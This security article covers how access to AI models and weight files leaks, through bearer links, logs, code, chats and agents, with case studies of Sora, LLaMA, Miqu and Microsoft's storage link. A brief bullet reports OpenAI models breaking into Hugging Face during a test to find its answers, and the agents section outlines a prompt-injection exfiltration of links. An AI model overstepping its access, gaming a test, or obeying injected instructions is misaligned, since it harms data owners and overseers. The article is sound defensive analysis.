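The group put a page on Hugging Face under the name "PR-Puppets", where visitors could type a description and receive a clip of up to ten seconds. An accompanying open letter complained that OpenAI was getting testing and publicity from artists for little or no pay, and that the company wanted to approve every video before anyone posted it. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) quotes one user who told others, "It can be shut down anytime, try it now!"

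Sora never left OpenAI's computers, although headlines described it as a leaked model. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it sent requests to OpenAI's own Sora API with fixed authentication data. The page was a public demo of the kind described above, and anyone with its address could use it. Every visitor's request carried the same stored credential, so OpenAI's server presumably treated it as a request from an invited tester.

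OpenAI shut off access the same day and said it had "temporarily paused user access" while it investigated. According to The Decoder, it had apparently blocked all of the early testers, so several hundred artists lost the tool because of what a few had done. OpenAI did not explain why it closed everyone's access. It may not have been able to tell quickly which tester's credential the page used, or it may have feared that other testers would do the same.

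Goldman points out that the artists did much less damage than a leak of the whole model, including its code and weights, would have. Visitors kept the videos they had made, but nobody could make another after OpenAI closed the endpoint.

### What would have limited each case

In the Mythos case, a valid credential reportedly gave access to more than Anthropic intended. In the Sora case, the credential worked as OpenAI had set it up to, but its holders chose to let others in. A control that would have stopped one incident could easily have missed the other.

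For Mythos, the most useful control would have been a list, attached to each key, of the models that key could open. Security advisers call this least privilege, and eSecurity Planet recommends it for outside firms in particular. A contractor hired to evaluate one model who guessed the location of another would then have received only an error. This would have worked only if the contractor was not supposed to have access to Mythos. If the contractor was, Anthropic would have needed to check the person as well as the key, for example by requiring a login from a device that the contractor's firm managed.

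Some familiar precautions would have done less. A random name for Mythos would have defeated a guess based on old naming patterns, but every authorised user would have had to know it, and any of them could have passed it on. Cancelling the accounts of contractors who leave is sensible, but it would not have helped here if the person involved was still employed, as The Next Web reports. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio Technologies, overstated the case when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". A server that blocks testers from opening other models is part of the architecture, unlike a contract that only forbids them to do so.

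None of this would have stopped the artists. They had permission to use Sora, so a list of allowed models would have let their requests through. OpenAI's confidentiality rule for testers already prohibited what the artists did, but people staging a public protest have accepted that they are breaking the rules.

Limiting each tester's use would have worked better. If each tester could make only 20 clips a day, a public page running on one tester's credential would stop after 20 clips, however many people visited it. A limit that low would annoy some honest testers, so a developer might allow more on request. OpenAI could also have watched for a sudden jump in the number of people using a single credential.

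Restricting each credential to the tester's own network would have blocked this page, which ran on Hugging Face, but a determined artist could still have passed the public's requests through a computer at home. Technical controls can make this kind of relaying slow and noticeable, but they cannot rule it out, because any tester who can use a model can at least type in somebody else's questions.

Separate credentials for each tester would at least have let OpenAI close one account and leave the rest open. Anthropic later closed access selectively, though for quite different reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that, after a US export order in June 2026, some early Mythos users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their preview access while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

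## By what routes do secret links leak?

Suppose the developer with the 400 GB checkpoint sends one of its three outside teams this link to a download page:

```
share.example-lab.com/d/9fK2vQx7LmT4wZ8rB1nYc6Hs
```

The page lists the 100 files and gives a signed link to each. An outsider has no realistic chance of guessing the 24 random characters, but within a week copies of the address could exist on a dozen computers that neither the developer nor the team controls. Tennison points out that most software does not treat web addresses as sensitive, so it displays, stores and shares them without special care.

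### Email and chat

The developer emails the link to the team's leader. The message may queue on several mail servers, where administrators might be able to read it, and part of its route may be unencrypted. The leader's computer may then save another copy in a backup. Tennison gives the example of a password-reset link that expires after 15 minutes. The short expiry time protects against someone who finds the backup later, but a determined attacker already watching the mail can use the link in time.

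A security scanner may open the link before the recipient does. Mail providers and company mail filters often forward suspicious links to services such as VirusTotal and URLScan.io, which visit the address and look for malware or fraud. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Silent Spill* that these services often leave the address visible in a public report so that others can look up the result without a new scan. An organisation can set its filter not to submit links to public services, but the sender usually has no say over the recipient's filter.

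The leader then pastes the link into the team's chat channel. Many chat services show previews of linked pages, and to make one, the chat company's server may open the link and copy the page's title. The company then has the address, and if the link works only once, the preview uses it up and the team gets an error message. The developer can avoid this by counting the link as used only when someone presses a button on the page, which preview programs generally don't do. The address still stays in the channel, where anyone who joins later can scroll up to it.

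### Text messages

*The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen after a link in a text message reaches a stranger. The researchers collected 33 million messages, containing 322,949 different links, from 25 public SMS gateways, websites that lend out phone numbers and show the incoming messages to every visitor. To find links that stay open for a long time, they opened them at least a year after the messages had arrived. A language model picked out pages that seemed to show personal data, and two reviewers checked each one.

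Researchers confirmed 701 links from 177 services that still exposed somebody's personal data. Some led to pre-filled loan applications with bank account numbers. The cause was a bearer link at 172 of the services, while at the other five the address or a redirect contained the personal data itself. About 46 per cent of the 701 links were more than two years old.

These figures show that many services, including 19 in finance, had no other protection once a link leaked. They don't measure how often private text messages leak, because the gateways had already published every message.

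Danish and colleagues also found that a stranger could guess some links, so a link can leak without anybody copying it. At 125 of the 172 services, the secret had less than 64 bits of randomness. The researchers changed characters by hand, up to ten times per service, and reached another person's data at 13 services. One car-transport company used an order number followed by two letters, and adding one to the number opened the next customer's quote. At the job site iHire, the secret was five characters long. The researchers got into a second user's account after two changes and could have replaced its password. iHire has since fixed the fault.

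An attacker could probably exploit between 13 and 125 services this way. The lower figure is likely too low because ten attempts by hand will miss many weak secrets. The higher figure is likely too high because even a 60-bit secret falls below the researchers' threshold, and an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second against 1,000 valid links of that strength would need about 36,500 years to find one.

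### The recipient's browser

When the leader opens the developer's link, the whole address appears in the address bar, where colleagues can read it during a shared presentation. The browser saves it in the history and, if the leader has turned on synchronisation, copies it to the browser company's servers and the leader's other devices. Extensions may be able to read it. Some browsers send visited addresses to a central server to check for fraudulent sites. Tennison also mentions that if someone copies the link with a stray space, a browser whose address bar doubles as a search box may send the whole secret to a search engine.

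A short script on the page can replace the displayed address with one that lacks the secret. This prevents accidental leaks from the address bar, but the user can no longer bookmark the page. The script also has to restore the secret address when the user leaves the page, or the browser history will not lead back to it.

Pages leak addresses to other websites as well. If the download page includes a logo from another site, the browser requests the logo and may add a line saying which page wanted it:

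```
GET /logo.png
Host: images.example.com
Referer: https://share.example-lab.com/d/9fK2vQx7LmT4wZ8rB1nYc6Hs
```

A secret link can leak through the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), which can carry the current page's address when a browser requests a file from another site. If a checkpoint's secret link opens a page with a logo hosted elsewhere, the header can give the logo's host a working link to the checkpoint. The main browsers now send other sites only the name of the page's site by default, but a page can loosen this setting and older programs may ignore it. The developer can tell browsers to omit the header by sending `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer` with the page.

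Another fix is to put the secret in the fragment, the part of an address after a `#`:

```
share.example-lab.com/d/#9fK2vQx7LmT4wZ8rB1nYc6Hs
```

The browser does not send the fragment to the server. It requests only `/d/`, and a script in the returned page reads the secret from the fragment and sends it in the body of a second request. This keeps the secret out of the Referer header and the usual server log, which records addresses.

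Tennison notes that a proposal called web-key recommends this design, but warns that other companies' scripts on the page can still read the fragment. For example, a visitor counter from an analytics company could record the full link. The developer should not load other companies' scripts on such a page.

| Fix | Where it prevents copies | Where copies remain |
|---|---|---|
| `no-referrer` policy | Other websites' logs | Address bar, history, the developer's own logs |
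| Secret in the fragment | Server logs and Referer headers | Address bar, history, records kept by scripts |
| No third-party scripts | Analytics and advertising companies | Address bar, history, server logs |
| Replacing the displayed address | Presentations and copied address bars | Server logs, extensions that read the address first |

URL fragments can't carry the signature in signed links to individual files. Amazon and Microsoft need to receive the signature with the request, which doesn't include the fragment, and command-line download programs don't run the page scripts that could read the fragment and send the signature.

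### Server and proxy logs

The leader now runs a list of commands on a university cluster to download the files, and each command contains a signed link. An encrypted connection hides the full address from strangers on the network, but the programs at both ends can still read and log it. The cluster may keep a history of commands. If a download fails, the error message may contain the link and be saved in a file that the whole department can read.

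AWS's *Logging interactions and mitigations* describes another copy of the link, in proxy logs. Some organisations route staff traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that decrypts requests to block or track them. Proxies commonly log the full address of each request, including the signature.

AWS recommends removing the signature before writing the address to a log. The signature in an Amazon link always has the same label and 64 digits, so a program can find and replace it:

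```
before:  /model-a/part-01.bin?X-Amz-Expires=86400&X-Amz-Signature=b71f04ce...93d8a25e
after:   /model-a/part-01.bin?X-Amz-Expires=86400&X-Amz-Signature=[removed]
```

The shortened line still shows which file somebody requested, which matters if the developer later needs the log as evidence. Amazon cleans S3's own logs in the same way.

A rule written for AWS links would miss Azure's, which label the signature `sig`. AWS also suggests deleting everything after the question mark, which would work for both. Neither rule would catch the secret in the developer's first link, because it is in the path and could look like a folder name. The developer would need a separate rule for paths that begin with `/d/`.

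The developer can apply these rules to its own logs but not to the university's, so it helps if links expire quickly. AWS notes that a logged link is less dangerous if it has expired by the time an outsider sees the log. A one-hour link in last month's log will usually have expired, but a one-year link may still work.

### Code and notebooks

On Thursday the team's statistician pastes the link into a notebook so that her analysis can load the files. She later publishes the notebook on GitHub. A colleague notices the link and the statistician deletes it, but GitHub keeps the old version in the project's history. Forks, which are copies of the project under other accounts, may also contain the link. Microsoft's exposed account SAS also reached the public through GitHub.

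The largest counts of such leaks come from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding secrets in code. The report covers keys, tokens and passwords of every kind, so bearer links are only part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. GitGuardian attributes 1,275,105 secrets that year to AI services, 81 per cent more than in 2024. It also counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys, about as many as in the previous year. Such a key may give access to public models only, or to everything private that its account can reach.

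Many owners apparently never cancel a leaked secret. GitGuardian reports that 64 per cent of the secrets leaked in 2022 are still valid. Deleting a secret from the code does not disable it, so the statistician should ask the developer to cancel a leaked link as soon as she finds it.

For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz, another security firm, examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found that 65 per cent had leaked at least one secret that it could verify. Its researchers looked beyond the companies' main projects, searching old versions, deleted forks and the personal projects of staff. One company with no public projects still had a leak, because its 14 members had GitHub accounts of their own.

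The 65 per cent figure does not reflect what each company's secrets could open, so individual cases are more informative about the risk to models. One company, which Wiz does not name, had left a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and these keys exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz also found keys belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, in scripts and notebooks. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to affected companies either failed to reach them or got no reply.

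The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used stolen credentials.

Developers can scan code for secrets before publishing it. Scanners work best on secrets with a recognisable form, and Wiz says that conventional scanners often miss the keys of newer AI services. The random string in the statistician's link would be even harder to recognise, unless the developer gave all its links a distinctive prefix and told the makers of scanners to look for it.

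### Public scanners and web archives

Ramadan and colleagues measured how much sensitive data public collections of links expose. Between January and April 2025 they gathered 6,094,475 addresses from three security scanners, the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages, and sites where people paste text and code. Their software kept 832,714 addresses that looked promising, for instance because they contained words such as "token" or were unusually long. It then visited these and discarded those that no longer responded or denied access, which left 149,450. It searched the remaining pages for signs of sensitive data and flagged 12,331 potential exposures. Authentication data, such as login tokens, was the largest category, at 43.3 per cent.

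| Source | Addresses | Potential exposures | Share of all exposures | Exposures per 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URLScan.io | 5,515,585 | 7,826 | 63.5% | 1.4 |
| Wayback Machine | 363,550 | 1,806 | 14.6% | 5.0 |
| VirusTotal | 132,919 | 1,445 | 11.7% | 10.9 |
| Hybrid Analysis | 68,892 | 963 | 7.8% | 14.0 |
| Paste sites | 13,529 | 291 | 2.4% | 21.5 |

URLScan.io accounts for most of the exposures because it supplied nine in ten of the addresses, though it had the lowest exposure rate of the five sources. Anyone can search its records in bulk, while other services restrict such searches. The rates can't be compared fairly because the researchers searched each source differently. On VirusTotal, for example, they looked specifically for payment, login and file-sharing sites.

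The researchers inspected random samples by hand to find out how often their software was wrong. In most categories they checked 30 to 34 pages and found that 10 to 15 per cent were false alarms, such as a label that named "Admin" as a page's author. They found none among 12 pages from electronic signature services. For authentication data, 3 of 30 were false alarms. Because that sample was small, the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent, so they estimated that at least 3,954 of the 5,343 flagged exposures were real.

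Even a correct match may not give a stranger access. The researchers' list of terms for authentication data includes `csrf` and `authenticity_token`, which refer to codes that websites put in ordinary forms to block forged requests. These codes give no access by themselves. The study's clearest dangers are far fewer: 26 live password-reset links, 83 API keys, 62 addresses with login tokens that lasted for days or had no expiry, and 12 open sessions for signing contracts.

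The collection cannot show how likely a secret link is to leak, because every address in it was already public. The 0.2 per cent obtained by dividing 12,331 by 6,094,475 is therefore not a leak rate. Calculating one would require the total number of secret links people had created, including those that stayed secret, and nobody has counted them. The 12,331 exposures would represent about 12 per cent of links if people had created 100,000, but only about 1 in 81,000 if they had created a billion.

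The 0.2 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of public addresses that expose something. The researchers searched for sites and words they expected to be risky, which pushes the figure up. They also left out links that had stopped working before they visited, which pushes it down, because a stranger might have used those links earlier.

When the researchers rechecked 2,000 of the flagged addresses after 75 days, 38 per cent were still open to anyone. They recommend that scanners hide likely secrets before publishing a report, or delay publication to give owners time to cancel a link. URLScan.io responded by asking which patterns it should hide. Automatic hiding, like log rules, will miss secrets in unusual places. An archive may also have saved the page as well as the address, and cancelling the link does not remove the saved copy.

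### Search engines

Search engines use programs called crawlers to collect pages, which they discover mainly by following links from other pages. If a member of the team posts the developer's address in a public forum, a crawler may find it, and the download page can then appear in search results.

When a user presses "share", the chatbot saves a copy of the conversation at a new address, which works as a bearer link. Search engines have repeatedly listed such addresses from more than one chatbot company, for at least three reasons.

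ChatGPT users had to choose an option to make a shared chat discoverable. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* found nearly 4,500 chats in Google's results in 2025, some about addiction or abuse, but 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that one researcher had collected almost 100,000, including what appeared to be confidential contracts. According to Morris (2025), OpenAI withdrew the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment".

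xAI's chatbot Grok gave users no such warning. Its share button published the links on Grok's own website, where search engines could read them, as Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, explains. More than 370,000 chats became searchable, a figure that Forbes first reported. At least one contained a password.

The third company was Anthropic, whose Claude chats turned up on Google in July 2026. Some reportedly contained keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*), API keys or access codes (Ancell, 2026, *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw*). Anthropic said that a shared chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it (Axios, 2026, *Users' Claude creations are showing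 up in Google search*).

That explains how Google could have found the links, but Anthropic had also tried to keep them out of search results. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* identifies a conflict between two of Anthropic's instructions. The shared chats were blocked in `robots.txt`, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not open. Each chat also carried a `noindex` instruction, which means that search engines should not list it. Because Google obeyed `robots.txt`, it could not open a chat to read the `noindex` instruction, but it could still list the chat's address if it found the link on another site.

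Search Engine Journal checked on 27 July and could not tell whether the `noindex` instruction was already there when Google first found the links. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* recounts that Anthropic had earlier told Forbes it blocked search engines from crawling its site. Such a block can prevent a search engine from reading the `noindex` instruction that would keep a page out of its results.

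A developer who wants to keep a download page out of search results should therefore let crawlers open it and send `noindex` with it. This works only with search engines that respect the instruction, and it doesn't disable the link. After the Claude chats disappeared from Google, Nolan found that many of the links still worked for people who had them, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that copies were already circulating online.

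### AI agents

Suppose the leader asks an AI agent to do the download. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and reading files or web pages. She pastes the link into her instructions, so it becomes part of the agent's context, the text the model works from at each step. If the model runs on another company's computers, the agent may resend that text at every step, so a task with 50 steps can send the link 50 times. The agent usually also saves a transcript of its work, which will contain the link.

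The agent can also copy the link into its own output. It may write the link into a script or print it in a log while debugging, and it may add both files to a public project. GitGuardian found that 3.2 per cent of public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since people still decide what to publish. People who use an agent may also work on different kinds of projects, such as ones that need more keys.

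Configuration files also leak secrets. Many agents connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and people often type the keys into its settings file. GitGuardian counted 24,008 exposed secrets in MCP settings files, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. Wiz found a key belonging to the speech company ElevenLabs in one such file. There seems to be no comparable count for agents' transcripts.

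An outsider can also try to extract the link through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. This can work because models do not reliably distinguish such instructions from their user's. For example, an attacker could hide a sentence in a web page that tells the agent to open an address on the attacker's server, with any links from its context appended to that address. If the agent obeys, the attacker's server logs the developer's link. Filtering out such sentences helps, but an attacker can keep rewording them until one gets through.

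The leader can reduce the damage by giving the agent a link that expires soon and lets it read only the files it needs. She should also check the transcript for secrets before sharing it, though by then the model's provider already has a copy. It is safer to keep the link out of the agent's context, for example by having a separate program add it to the agent's requests.

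## What happened when access to weight files went wrong?

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a storage link in a public GitHub project so that anyone could download their image-recognition models. When the security company Wiz found the link in 2023, anyone who visited the page could also use it to read, change or delete 38 terabytes of private company files.

Meta and Mistral, a French AI company, instead lost control of model weights when somebody passed on files that the companies had given to selected outsiders.

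### Microsoft's storage link, 2020 to 2023

The project, `robust-models-transfer`, linked to an Azure address for downloading the models. The address contained an account SAS, a signed link that can cover a whole storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link covered the whole account, which also held backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. The account would still have looked private to an administrator who inspected it, because creating a SAS link does not change the account's settings.

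| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date moves to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the link |
| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the link on GitHub |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
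| 18 September 2023 | The incident becomes public |

A signed link's expiry date can't be changed, so somebody must have signed a new link in October 2021, the day after the old one expired, presumably because downloads had stopped working. That would have been a good time to check how much the link covered, but the new link was issued with a validity of 30 years.

Without that renewal, access would have ended after 442 days instead of lasting almost three years. The private files may have been exposed for less time, since Wiz does not say when the backups reached the account or whether the first link gave as much access as the second.

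Microsoft (2023) confirmed the main facts but described the damage more narrowly. It said the exposed information concerned two former employees and included their messages with colleagues. That fits Wiz's figures, since two people's chat histories could easily contain messages from more than 350 others. Microsoft also said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the passwords and keys that Wiz found. These may have stopped working when the two employees left, but Microsoft gave no explanation. It also did not mention that the link gave write access. Neither company reported whether anyone else had opened the private files.

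Microsoft disclosed that its own scanner, which regularly rescans the full history of its public GitHub projects for secrets, had already detected this link, but the finding had been marked as a false alarm. Microsoft said it had fixed the cause, and that the scan it provides for all public code on GitHub would now flag any SAS link with an excessive lifetime or permissions. Previously, that scan had looked for links to sensitive content, such as private keys.

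Wiz and Microsoft disagree about how much the technology is to blame. Wiz calls account SAS links unsafe for sharing files with outsiders, partly because Azure doesn't record their creation. Microsoft replied that neither Azure's storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability. Microsoft is right in the narrow sense that the link did what its settings allowed, but Azure let an employee publish a link that gave full control of an account for 30 years. Allowing such links makes a serious mistake easy to make and hard to notice.

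### From a writable link to malicious code

The write permission could have harmed people outside Microsoft. The project told its readers to download a model file and load it with a script. According to Wiz, the file was in a format based on pickle, the Python programming language's built-in way of saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include an instruction to run a command. In plain words, an altered model file might contain:

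```
create a table of numbers
fill it with 0.0132, -0.2107, 0.0894 ...
fetch a program from attacker.example and run it
```

An attack would have taken four steps:

1. The attacker copies the link from GitHub and downloads a model file.
2. The attacker adds a command to the file and leaves the weights as they were.
3. The attacker uses the same link to upload the altered file under the original name.
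4. A researcher follows Microsoft's instructions and loads the file, and the command runs on the researcher's computer.

The model would still recognise images correctly, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect anything. The GitHub page would also look the same, because the attacker would have changed only the file in storage.

Wiz did not report that anyone had tampered with the files. It writes that such an attack would have infected every user who trusted Microsoft's GitHub project, but that is too strong, because people who had downloaded the models before the tampering would have been safe.

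A read-only link would have blocked step 3. Microsoft could also have listed a hash of each model file on the GitHub page and had the script check every download against it. The storage link gave no access to GitHub, so an attacker could not have used it to change the list. This check would also have caught weights altered to, for example, make the model misread certain images. A file format that stores only numbers would have stopped the hidden command but not the altered weights.

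Attackers can target software releases as well as model files. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes two ways attackers could have used overly permissive SAS links to replace official releases of Microsoft PC Manager, a maintenance program for Windows, with malware. According to Trend Micro, Microsoft responded by advising researchers that they may simply report a link that looks too permissive, and that using one to open other people's data breaks the rules of its reward programme.

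### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to selected researchers. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. Successful applicants received a link by email. A surviving copy of Meta's download script has a blank at the top for the "presigned url from email".

The script also shows that the emailed link could open all the models. The link contained an asterisk, which the script replaced with the name of each file in turn, so Meta must have used a form of signature that accepts a pattern instead of one exact file name. This was convenient for the researchers, but anyone else who got hold of the link could also use it to download every model.

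On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent for downloading LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a file by torrent also send pieces of it to one another. No single company can switch off a torrent, because the copies are on the users' own computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

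The best account of the next two days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn. He began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working link to Meta's server. Presser concluded that Meta had sent it to the leaker, who had included it by accident. He published a script that used the link, and Meta closed the link about two hours later.

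By then, closing the link made little difference. The four models totaled 235 gigabytes, and Presser recorded downloading them in 98 minutes on a server in Chicago, so anyone who started promptly with a similar connection could have finished before the deadline. Within another 90 minutes, he had put his own copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and changed the script to fetch the files from there. The torrent was also still available.

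Presser's test also showed that the leaker had not altered the weights. A torrent includes a hash of each piece, and the files he had downloaded from Meta matched those hashes.

The link became public only when the files leaked. Presser assumed that an approved researcher had redistributed the model. That is the most likely explanation, but his discovery doesn't prove it. It indicates that somebody downloaded the files with a particular researcher's link, but that could have been a colleague to whom the researcher had forwarded the email, or an intruder in the researcher's mailbox. Presser expected Meta to find the leaker by comparing the link with those it had sent. This would identify the person to whom Meta had issued the link, who may not have been the person who used it.

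Meta did not present the release as a mistake. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aims to share models like LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate them.

### Miqu, January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the language model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day. The model's quality surprised people who tried it. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some wondered whether Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

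Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded in a public post, which TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. The leaked version was quantised, meaning it stored its numbers less precisely to run on smaller computers. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model.

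This case is clearer than LLaMA's because the developer itself said that someone at an authorised recipient had released the files. Mensch did not say how Mistral had delivered them to the customer, so it may not have used a bearer link. He also did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the source. A watermark unique to each customer could identify the source, but only after the leak.

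Mistral seems not to have tried to get the model back. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, joking that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be removed. He had little reason to worry about an old model that, by his account, Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

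A removal request would have had a limited effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for models whose developers publish the weights deliberately. When a site such as Hugging Face takes a model down, many casual users can no longer find it, but determined users can still get it from anyone who kept a copy.

### Three kinds of failure

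These cases involve three different failures, and LLaMA involved two of them.

| Failure | Example | Controls on the link that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens too much | Microsoft's storage link | Narrow scope and read-only permission; an early expiry shortens the exposure |
| The link reaches the wrong people | Meta's link, which Presser found in the torrent | An early expiry, a limit on downloads, cancellation, or a check on who is using it |
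| A recipient copies the files | Miqu and, probably, the LLaMA torrent | None, once the recipient has the files |

Microsoft's link was meant for everybody, so checking visitors' identities would not have helped. Microsoft's researchers needed to limit what the link gave access to. Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, which is probably the best protection available for public models. Somebody will eventually set a link's scope too wide again, but a stranger who explores an account containing only public models will find nothing private. A separate account would not have prevented tampering, so the link would still have needed to be read-only.

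Link controls could have done more about the link that Presser found. The limits Meta now sets on emailed Llama links might have shut out most of the people who ran his script, without Meta having to notice the problem first, as it did when it cancelled the link. But all of those people could have used the torrent instead and waited until the next day, so even a perfectly controlled link would have slowed the spread of LLaMA only slightly.

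A link cannot stop an authorised recipient from copying files. Even a link that worked only once, for one named person on one machine, would have given the Mistral customer the same files. Developers can choose recipients carefully, make them sign contracts and mark each copy, but these measures work by deterring leaks. They are weakest against someone who expects to remain anonymous or thinks that publishing the model is a public service.

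An evaluation endpoint avoids this problem. The Decoder reports that forum members used Claude Mythos Preview, but not that they obtained its weights. A developer that sends out weights instead has to trust every recipient not to publish them, and should probably send only weights it could accept becoming public.

### Leaks, thefts and later cases

Bengio and colleagues write that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. By then the LLaMA files had been on public networks for more than two and a half years. This does not contradict their statement, because they list theft and leakage as separate ways closed weights can get out.

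A leak commonly means that someone who received the files legitimately passes them on, or that the owner exposes them by mistake. Theft means taking files that the owner never agreed to hand over. The boundary is not sharp, because an employee may be allowed to open a file at work but not to take it home, and a court can treat taking it home as theft.

On 29 January 2026, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). He hid the copying by pasting material into a notes application on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDF files, according to The Hacker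 News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026).

The published list of trade secrets covers Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but not model weights. Copying text into a notes application would hardly work for hundreds of gigabytes of numbers, but an engineer with access to a weight file could look for another way to copy it. Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees could read them. The jury convicted him anyway, but a developer that gave thousands of employees access to its weights would still have thousands of potential leakers.

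Several other security failures at AI companies became public in 2026, and none is known to have involved stolen weights:

- In March, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, including drafts about the unreleased Mythos model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports. This resembles Microsoft's failure, since Anthropic had opened more than it intended.
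- In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The models were looking for the answers to the test.
- By October, prosecutors had charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The alleged target was confidential conversation about OpenAI's technology.

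The July breach is the most worrying of these for weights, because Hugging Face stores private models that an attacker might access with stolen credentials. Still, no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights appears to have become public by early October 2026.

That is limited reassurance, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The developer may never notice the theft, or may notice and keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and note that some developers have made no public commitments about securing their weights. Less capable attackers have had opportunities too, since anyone who found the token to about 1,000 private models before Wiz did could have downloaded all of them without breaking into anything.

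## When should a link expire, and can it be revoked?

A developer can cancel a random-string link by deleting its entry from the server's table. Anyone who opens the link after that gets an error, even if it had not expired. A signed link can't be cancelled this way because it has no entry in a table. The server accepts it as long as its signature is correct and its expiry time has not passed, even if the developer knows it has leaked.

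Revoking a link means invalidating it before its stated expiry. To revoke a signed link, the developer has to change something else that the server checks when a request arrives.

| What the developer changes | Why the link then fails | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key | The server no longer accepts signatures made with the old key | Every other link signed with that key |
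| The signer's permissions | A link allows only what its signer may do at that moment | The signer's other work that needs those permissions |
| A stored policy that the link names | The server looks up the link's terms and finds none | Every other link that names the policy |
| A deny list | The server finds this link on a list of refused ones | Nothing |

Only a deny list can cancel one link without affecting anything else. The server has to check every request against the list, a lookup that signed links otherwise avoid. The list can stay short because the developer can remove each entry once its link would have expired. But AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) describes three ways to cancel an S3 link early, all of which act on the signer. A developer that wants a deny list would probably have to put its own server in front of the storage.

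Renaming the file is a cruder way to revoke a link. A signed link names its file, so renaming `model-a/part-01.bin` breaks every existing link to it. All recipients lose access at once, but the developer doesn't need to know who signed the leaked link.

### Amazon's seven-day limit

An S3 link can last up to seven days if it is created with software, but only from one minute to 12 hours if it is created in Amazon's web console.

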